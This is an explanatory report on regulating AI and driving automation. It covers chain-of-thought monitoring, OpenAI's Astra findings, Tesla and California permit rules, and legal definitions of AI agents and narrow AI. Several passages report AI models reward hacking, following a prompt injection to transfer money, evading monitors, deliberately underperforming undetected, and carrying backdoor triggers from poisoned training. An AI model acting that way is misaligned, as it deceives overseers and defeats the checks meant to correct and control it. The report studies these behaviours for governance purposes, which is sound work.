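Consumers are less able than doctors to check software's reasoning. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026), a commentary by a student fellow at Harvard's health law centre and a Harvard law student, argues that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should intervene.

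### Why written reasoning may expose bad intent

Today's most advanced models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to a scratchpad. A model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it in the next step.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that reason in readable text give developers an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag a suspicious action before the model takes it. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack", and one that fell for a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. The paper has authors from most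 of the leading AI companies and from outside groups.

One reason to trust a model's written reasoning is that developers mostly don't grade it. When they train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, they reward a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning before it. The model therefore gets no direct reward for leaving a bad intention out of its reasoning, although it does get one for leaving a bad intention out of its answer.

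Another reason is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, much as most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 738 by 694. Nearly all advanced models are transformers, in which information passes up through a stack of layers and can return to an earlier layer only as written text. Any long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. If a model needs a complicated plan to sabotage a project without detection, at least part of the plan should appear there.

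This argument doesn't cover misbehaviour that takes little thought. A model could leave a known fault in a program without writing a word about it. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning might be harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal calculations. The words might also lose their ordinary meanings as training continues. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a harmless-looking chain of thought isn't strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model could do without one.

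### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and each of the available measures can mislead:

| Measure | What the tester does | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Asks another model whether the reasoning is easy to follow | Clear text may leave out the real reason |
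| Coverage | Checks whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer | The model may have reached it another way |
| Causal relevance | Changes the text to see if the answer changes | Other reasoning may go on unwritten |
| Ability without writing | Tests how well the model reasons when it can't write anything down | A model that needs the text may still write misleading text |
| Controllability | Tests how far the model can alter its reasoning text on instruction | A model that can't do this on request may still leave things out |
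| Detection | Counts how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in simulated tasks | Real misbehaviour may look different |

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes legibility and coverage as measures because they are easy to score with any capable language model. Detection is closest to what a regulator cares about, but measuring it requires realistic tests in which a model misbehaves. Korbak and colleagues add that a good average score may not be enough, because the greatest risk may come from a model or attacker trying to avoid detection.

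### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

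OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating text would also get fewer flags.

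The decline may continue. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and colleagues (2026) reported on two proxies for monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The first is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the second is how well it can control what it writes there. Models that predict text better before reasoning training, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call the proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors, which is a reason not to treat controllability as evidence of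 deception.

### Would a reward spoil the signal?

Suppose a regulator offered a shorter safety case to any model whose reasoning scored at least 90 out of 100 for legibility. A developer whose model scored 85 could train it on the score itself. The model would soon reach 90, but the training would reward text that looks clear, whether or not it still matched the computation behind the answer. The regulator would be worse off because its own rule would have weakened the signal it relied on.

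Korbak and colleagues warn about this kind of training, even when it only shortens the reasoning or gives it a certain style. Less direct pressure can also do damage. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and repair flaws in training, they may end up selecting for models whose flaws the monitor misses.

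For the same reason, they make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the chain of thought. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies would then want the text to look safe, to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

A regulator could deny the favoured category to any developer that trains on a model's reasoning text. Checking this would require access to training records. But Korbak and colleagues think that training the reasoning directly might, in some cases, make models much safer with a small loss in monitorability, and a strict ban would rule that out.

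A good result on a test of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning would be harder to fake, provided that the model couldn't underperform on purpose. A developer could do well on the test by choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. A category with lighter rules could reward this choice without anyone training the model's written reasoning to look good to a monitor.

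### The price of readable reasoning

Existing proposals ask for disclosure or common standards, not lighter duties. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when making decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead an industry-wide standard after the news about Astra.

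Readable reasoning already helps developers argue that their models are safe. OpenAI, for example, calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. If the law required a safety case for every powerful model, developers of monitorable models would find it easier to make one, even without a special regulatory category.

The savings from less readable designs may be much larger. Part of Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, halving that would save $500 million a year, ten times the $50 million cost of the safety case in the earlier example. Unwritten reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to copy by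 training on its output.

Pachocki told critics that OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible, and that monitoring may get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies going further. Lighter rules wouldn't stop those companies if the rules were worth less to them than the computing power they saved. A requirement on every company would remove the advantage of going first.

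Either kind of rule would need someone outside the company to verify its claims. After Astra's release, Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues who had raised similar concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute OpenAI's account.

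In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

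## How has autonomy worked as a legal category for cars?

The FDA's exemption for clinical software is based on the assumption that a doctor will check the program's recommendations. Car regulators make a similar assumption about drivers. In California, a car that steers itself falls under the ordinary rules for cars as long as a person has to watch the road. If nobody has to, its maker needs special permits.

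### The six levels

The line comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body that first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts features by who does which part of the driving:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | When the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
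| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System brings the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could go | System | System |

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking. Features at Levels 1 to 4 may work only in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the driver can look away while the system is on, but must be ready to take over.

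SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively verify a driving feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. Two cars might drive the same route equally well, but one is Level 2 because its maker expects the driver to watch, and the other is Level 4 because its maker doesn't. Poor performance doesn't change a level either, and a Level 3 system remains Level 3 even if its user falls asleep.

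SAE assigns levels according to what a system is designed to do. This is reasonable for an engineering vocabulary, and SAE stresses that its document imposes no requirements. But California built its permit rules on the levels, while its statute on autonomous vehicles refers to technology with the capability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Intent and capability usually match in a finished product, but they differ in a car that is meant to drive itself and can't yet do so safely. SAE classifies a test car designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Regulators who graded AI agents by level would have the same difficulty with unfinished agents.

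### What changes at Level 3

In California, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test a car at Level 3 or above on public roads. Under the rules that applied until 2026, it also needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, and trained test drivers. It had to report any collision within ten days and file a yearly count of disengagements, the occasions when the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Selling the car to the public or carrying passengers without a driver required further permits, and none of these requirements applied at Level 2.

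Federal rules differ less between Level 2 and the higher levels. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The requirement covers all these levels but is less strict for Level 2. Since June 2025, a company has not had to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The public may also learn little from a report. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, with details redacted.

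### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, turns at junctions and stops at lights on city streets. Tesla told the DMV that FSD was a Level 2 system. A March 2021 call with Tesla also indicated this to the DMV, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Confesses to California DMV Self-Driving Tech is Overhyped* (2021). Tesla's customers could therefore test the software without the training or reports that the permit rules required.

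Tesla had a good argument that its cars were at Level 2 in capability. The software could not drive safely without drivers, and Tesla told them to watch the road at all times.

In JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous-vehicle safety, judged Tesla's FSD Beta releases by what the system was intended to do. Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which matches SAE's definition of Level 4. Tesla called the customers beta testers, but California allows only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees to test autonomous cars, and a designee drives the manufacturer's car, not their own. Widen and Koopman concluded that, under the law, Tesla had deployed its cars rather than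 tested them, apparently without the permit that deployment requires.

They also found that Tesla's letters to the DMV committed it to very little. One letter described only what the software could do at the time. In another, Tesla promised that the "final release" would be Level 2, but the company could keep the software in beta for as long as it liked.

Their approach relies heavily on what a company says in public, so a quieter company with the same software and plans would be harder to catch. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2021), instead proposes separating finished products that work like cruise control from test platforms, which would have to follow a safety standard for road testing. A regulator could then ask whether a company was still developing its software on public roads, which is easier to establish than what the company ultimately intended.

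The DMV had once taken a stricter view. In December 2016 Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because its employees supervised the cars. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) criticised Uber then and Tesla five years later on the grounds that California's rules provide for testing with a driver, so they must cover unfinished systems that a driver supervises. The DMV had applied this reading to cars supervised by a company's employees, but not to cars supervised by customers with no special training.

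Hawkins reported for The Verge that the DMV said it was "revisiting" its view after a state senator wrote to it in December 2021. The department did not move FSD into the permit system. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) still describes FSD as Level 2, with the driver responsible throughout.

The DMV pursued Tesla for false advertising instead. In December 2025 it ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Its case cited the same sentence that Widen and Koopman had used as evidence that Tesla intended to build an autonomous car. The DMV argued that the sentence was false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. In its view, Tesla had to change its wording rather than get a permit.

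An administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV gave Tesla time to comply, and Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. Tesla still sued to overturn the ruling, claiming that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

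The products changed too, though not in a way that obviously helps safety. According to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026), new Teslas in the United States and Canada have come with only cruise control since January 2026. Owners who want the car to steer, even just to stay in lane, must subscribe to FSD, which attempts the whole trip. Tesla may have done this for the subscription income.

### A bigger step in 2026

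In April 2026 the DMV adopted what California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update to its autonomous vehicle rules since 2018. The new rules open the permit system to heavy trucks and add duties for all makers of autonomous vehicles, including safety cases, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that cars must log 50,000 test miles, and trucks 500,000, before moving to the next stage. Police can also send a maker a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Because these duties fall on autonomous vehicles, makers now avoid more regulation by staying at Level 2.

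The DMV can also act much faster against cars that legally count as autonomous. The dispute over the names of Tesla's Level 2 features took years. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from California's freeways after several of its cars drove into active construction zones. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that Waymo then paused freeway service throughout the United States and filed two safety recalls.

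### Controlling the words

China has also restricted how all carmakers describe Level 2 systems. In March 2025, three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before the crash. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and not to test unfinished software on customers. The ban on testing addresses the practice Widen and Koopman objected to, and it doesn't require anyone to decide the software's level.

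China has since begun to allow Level 3 cars, approving the first two models for limited roads in December 2025. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen has started testing there and hopes to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027.

European regulators have to approve even a supervised system before drivers can use it. Tesla's system got its first provisional approval from the Netherlands in April 2026, and in November Italy became the twelfth EU country to accept it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). Tesla renamed the system in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. A carmaker that stays at Level 2 avoids less scrutiny in Europe than in California, because European officials examine the car whether it is Level 2 or higher.

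### Britain's authorisation model

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the state decides whether a car is self-driving. To qualify, a car must have a feature that its maker intends to drive autonomously and that can do so safely and legally. A maker's claim is not enough to establish either the intent or the capability. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody monitors it in order to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles, which aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

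When a car is authorised as self-driving, a company becomes responsible for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but must take over when the car signals them to. An injured person claims from the insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A company commits an offence if it markets an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it drives itself.

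British authorisation lets a maker sell customers the legal right to stop watching the road, whereas a Californian permit mostly imposes duties. But a British maker can still avoid the scheme by telling customers to supervise the car. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how many makers will want authorisation.

### Did makers stay at Level 2?

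By September 2026, Tesla ran robotaxis without safety monitors in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had monitors under California's permit rules, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). This is evidence that permits affect when a company removes the safety monitor. It doesn't show that the same permits kept FSD at Level 2 in customers' cars, since Tesla calls it Level 2 throughout the United States.

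Other makers had their own reasons to avoid Level 3. Audi developed a Level 3 traffic-jam system for its A8 but gave up on it in 2020, while the law was still unsettled. Mercedes got a Californian permit in 2023 for a system that worked only in slow traffic on certain freeways. In early 2026 it reportedly left the system out of its updated S-Class because few customers wanted it and it cost a lot to build. In terms of the switching condition, Level 3 added duties and hardware but offered drivers little benefit, so makers might have stayed at Level 2 even with lighter permit rules.

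A Level 2 classification does not fully protect a maker from liability. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death in a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and awarded about $243 million against it, although the driver had admitted he was not watching the road.

### Was Level 2 safer?

Level 2 safety depends on the driver's attention, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In a study by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, 20 volunteers drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Those with Volvo's Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, but the result suggests that drivers pay less attention as they learn to trust the system.

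A better system can be more dangerous if its driver becomes less alert. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If engineers improve the system until it makes a serious mistake only every 5,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches just 40%, one gets through about every 8,300 miles.

US federal rules don't require a Level 2 car to check that the driver is watching the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards that 14 Level 2 systems used to keep drivers attentive, and gave 11 its lowest rating. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes of Teslas that may have been using Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen the warnings. These counts don't establish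 that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they don't compare crashes per mile on similar roads.

Studies of Nissan and BMW models by the insurers' institute and a sister organisation found no clear evidence that partial automation (Level 2) prevents crashes, although simpler features such as automatic emergency braking do. Waymo, whose cars operate at Level 4, reports far fewer serious injuries than human drivers would cause on the same kinds of roads. However, its own researchers produced those figures, and its cars drive only in areas the company has chosen. Too few Level 3 cars are on the road to make a comparison.

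## Can the law define and test agency and narrowness in AI?

Driving consists of the same few tasks in every car, so SAE could define its levels of driving automation by who does each one. AI agents have no such list, and the same agent may fix software and order office supplies. A law that gave lighter duties to passive or narrow AI would have to define "passive" and "narrow" for all of these uses, in terms an inspector could check.

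### Agents in existing law

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody exactly specified, even if a person has to supply every input. A spam filter meets this requirement, as does an agent that works alone for days, so the requirement doesn't separate agents from simpler tools. The Commission wants providers to consider a system's autonomy when they plan human oversight, but the definition doesn't attach a duty to any level of autonomy.

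The word "infers" does more to separate AI from other software. Software that learned from data counts as AI, and so do older expert systems that reason from knowledge specialists wrote down. Programs that only follow human-written rules do not count, but they are hard to tell apart from expert systems, whose knowledge may itself consist of rules. Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, complain that the guidelines leave many cases unclear. They add that this may not matter in practice, because the Act's heavy duties apply to a few uses for which the software will usually be AI by any definition. Unclear cases would matter more under a favoured category for non-agents, because the definition alone would decide a product's duties.

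The Act doesn't define agents separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. It also quotes a published answer on agents in which the Commission assumes that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model. That assumption fits the agents companies now sell to office workers, but it leaves out a trading program that learned a single market by trial and error. Aguirre lists trading bots among his examples of strong autonomy.

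Few US laws refer to AI agents explicitly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). The law firm thinks that the "electronic agent" in the E-SIGN Act, a 2000 law on electronic contracts, is broad enough to cover them. A more recent description comes from Senator Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page summary of a draft bill on competition between agents. *Mind The Gap* collects eleven more definitions from regulators and other bodies, including the three at the bottom of this table:

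| Text | What counts as an agent | Included by mistake | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US E-SIGN Act (2000) | A program that acts or responds without a person's review at the time | An online shop's automatic order confirmation | An agent whose user approves every step without reading it |
| Draft US AI AGENT Act (2026) | A system that perceives its environment, acts autonomously or by preset rules, and makes decisions with minimal oversight | A thermostat | An agent that a person supervises only in name |
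| European Data Protection Supervisor | A system that coordinates several smaller agents | A team of models that only searches the web and writes summaries | A single model with full access to a bank account |
| New South Wales guidance (2025) | Software that acts towards a goal and adapts continuously through learning | A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections | Most current agents, whose models stay fixed after release |
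| New Zealand guidance (2025) | A system that designs its own workflow and uses tools to do tasks for a user | A research assistant that only searches and summarises | An agent that makes large payments by following a fixed workflow |

The E-SIGN definition can safely be broad because it only stops people from rejecting a contract on the ground that a program made it. Mistakes would do more harm in a scheme that favours non-agents. The maker of the thermostat would face heavy duties, and every system in the last column would get light ones.

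*Mind The Gap* argues that legal definitions overlook tools and permissions because of the habit of describing software in human terms, such as "reason", "decide" and "learn". But its own proposed definition also uses such terms, describing agents as "perceiving context" and "planning". It also requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, although the article says autonomy is not.

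Legislators have trouble settling on a definition too. SB 1106, a California bill, would define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, committee amendments would replace the bill's definition with another from the same author. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported the bill only if the definition was changed.

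### How researchers describe agency

Researchers mostly treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who suggested the agency threshold for critical sectors described earlier, identify four traits that increase it:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
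- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its makers had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate differences in agency. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the user names the topic and gets a review, without choosing which papers matter. Like Safin and Balta, Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, and they regard many factory robots as autonomous but without agency.

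Chan and colleagues give no weights for the four traits, so two regulators could rank the same pair of systems differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each system a profile on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Comparing profiles shows that a self-driving car and a coding agent can be similarly autonomous but differ greatly in generality. A statute would still have to specify which profiles qualify for lighter duties.

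Levels are easier to write into law. Feng and colleagues, whose 2025 scheme Safin and Balta adapt, define five levels of autonomy by what the person does. At the lowest, the person is an operator who gives each command. Above that, the person is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for direction, then an approver of important actions, and finally an observer who can step in. Safin and Balta add five levels of agency, based on what the system can reach:

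1. It works only on text that the user supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads outside sources.
4. It makes changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, uses five levels of autonomy to divide liability between users and developers. Interface expects this to steer design. If the most autonomous agents had to meet a higher standard of care, developers might prefer Level 3 or 4 agents that ask the user to approve transactions. Interface also warns that users might deploy Level 5 agents carelessly if they expect to escape liability. In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at Level 3, but in the main text it starts to shift at Level 4. Interface admits that putting the levels into practice is a key challenge,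 because autonomy depends on an agent's tools, its restrictions and the way people work with it.

An inspector might be able to assess an agent without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) score an agent's orchestration code for impact and oversight. This code is the part of the scaffold that decides when to call the model and its tools. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for agents. An inspector could see from such code whether the agent can send a payment and whether it has to stop for approval first. This is cheaper and safer than running an untested agent. But it requires access to the code, which a customer can replace the next day, and it reveals little about what the model will do with its permissions.

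### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) tries to measure one of Chan's four traits mathematically. The intuition is that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps predict what it does.

To apply the measure, the researcher picks a possible goal and imagines a range of goal-seekers, from one that chooses at random to one that always chooses best. They then take the goal-seeker that best predicts the system's actual choices and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with *n* options:

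goal-directedness = average of log₂(*p*) − log₂(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the probability that the best-fitting goal-seeker gave to the option the system chose. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, can smell which side the cheese is on, and goes to the cheese nine times out of ten. The best-fitting goal-seeker picks the cheese with probability 0.9, so the score is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

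A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0. The scores add up over a series of decisions. If nobody knows the goal, the researcher can test many possible goals and take the highest score.

The measure gives "goal-directed" an exact meaning, but a regulator could not use it on a language-model agent yet. Someone would have to list the agent's options, its candidate goals and how each action affects the world, which is feasible in a maze but not for an agent that can type anything into a browser. MacDermott and colleagues' experiments are small. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations observed, so it could miss an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

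A high score isn't a sign of danger either. A program that always finds the best of 30 chess moves scores 4.9 bits a move, far more than the mouse, but it can only play chess.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a building firm uses the same model in three ways to handle its suppliers' invoices:

- Chat without tools. The bookkeeper pastes in an invoice. The model points out that the amount doesn't match the order and drafts a complaint, which the bookkeeper sends.
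- Browser with confirmation. The model logs in to the firm's bank, fills in the payment and waits until the bookkeeper clicks "confirm".
- Unattended loop. A program wakes the model every hour. It reads the inbox, pays the invoices it judges correct and disputes the others, and nobody looks until the end of the month.

The definitions sort the three settings as follows:

| Definition | Chat without tools | Browser with confirmation | Unattended loop |
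|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system | AI system | AI system |
| Draft AI AGENT Act | Probably not an agent | Unclear | Agent |
| Person's role, from Feng and colleagues | Operator | Approver | Observer |
| Agency level, from Safin and Balta | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy level, from Interface | Not an agent | 3 or 4 | 5 |

The model is the same in all three columns. Agency jumps when the firm connects the bank account, and autonomy jumps when the firm removes the confirmation step. Interface's scheme is least helpful for the browser, which could fall on either side of the point where liability starts to shift to the developer.

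Suppose criminals send the firm 100 forged invoices and the model wrongly accepts 5. In the unattended loop, the firm pays all 5. In the browser, a careful bookkeeper might catch 4 of them, so the firm would pay only 1. If the bookkeeper clicks "confirm" without looking, the firm pays all 5 again, although neither the model nor the code has changed.

Agency therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the use together. The scaffold determines what the system can reach, and the use determines how much a person checks. *Mind The Gap* attributes agency almost entirely to the scaffold. It holds that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is highly agentic. The paper is right about access, but the model still limits how much an agent can achieve with it. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run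 an office vending machine, and Claude lost money. Months later, with improved models and better oversight tools, it did substantially better in the company's offices, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

A regulator deciding what belongs in a favoured category can therefore classify a running system much more reliably than a model. The building firm, or the company that sold it the invoice software, could show an inspector the tools, the permissions and the approval step. The laboratory that trained the model can't promise what others will connect it to, so it could claim lighter duties for the model itself only if the model would make a poor agent no matter who used it.

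### What a system "can easily be made to" do

Aguirre's tiers deal with this problem by also counting what a system "can easily be made to" do. All three of the building firm's settings would be classified the same way, because the firm switched between them without changing the model.

The word "easily" is hard to test because Aguirre doesn't say how much time, money or skill it allows. A regulator could fix these in advance, for example by giving two competent engineers a week, publicly available software and $10,000 of computing power, and then testing what they built. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes a similar duty for developers of the most powerful models. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires them to draw out a model's abilities, including with tools or scaffolds, and to assess how the model behaves over sequences of actions.

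The result of a test like this would change as public scaffolds improved. A model that the engineers couldn't turn into an agent in January might be easy to convert by June, and its developer would lose the lighter treatment without having changed anything. The test also works only if the model performs as well as it can, and OpenAI found with Astra that some models can deliberately underperform without being detected.

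How easily people can turn a model into an agent also depends on how the company distributes it. Anyone who can download a model can run it in a loop. Converting it is harder if customers can reach it only through a website that blocks automated use, but a test would then measure the company's security more than the model's design. Aguirre would give little credit for such restrictions. He would have assessors assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

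### Four ways to test narrowness

Aguirre compares narrow AI to conventional software, whose range of behaviour is predictable even when its results aren't. A chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but it won't do anything except play chess. A regulator could look for this property in a system's training data, range of tasks, refusals or test results.

Training data is the hardest of these to fake, provided that inspectors can see the records. A model that has learned only from protein structures can't write a phishing email. Inspectors have to look at what the data contains, because the training task can be misleading. Language models are general because predicting the next word well takes so many different abilities, but Aguirre notes that some people call them narrow because they learn only that one task.

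Customers can see the range of tasks a system performs, but how wide that range is depends on how people count tasks. Aguirre lists voice assistants such as Siri as narrow, though Siri sets alarms, plays music and sends messages. A vendor might describe "office administration" as one task. Running a vending machine also sounds like a single job, but when Anthropic's system did it at the *Wall Street Journal*, it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic had given a general model a narrow job, and the model could still do anything its tools allowed.

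The easiest way to make an AI system look narrow is to have it refuse requests outside its stated purpose. For example, a developer can train or instruct a general model to refuse every question that isn't about cooking. The model keeps its other abilities, and a user may find a wording that gets past the refusals or remove them by further training. A regulator can therefore learn something about the developer's intentions from refusals, but little about what the system could do.

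Capability tests check for the abilities directly. An inspector gives the cooking assistant tasks from chemistry, programming and law, and tries hard to get useful answers. Success at a few tasks shows that the system isn't narrow, but failure is weaker evidence that it is. If a system fails all 300 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the inspector can be 95% confident that it would succeed at no more than about 1% of the pool. That estimate doesn't cover tasks outside the pool, or users who ask more cleverly than the inspector did.

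Further training on one task doesn't make a general model narrow, and it can change behaviour far from that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

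Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful training data, so ordinary specialised training may not have this effect. But their experiment shows that a regulator can't assume that specialising a model for hospital use changes only how it answers medical questions. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so an inspector who didn't know the trigger would have missed the misbehaviour.

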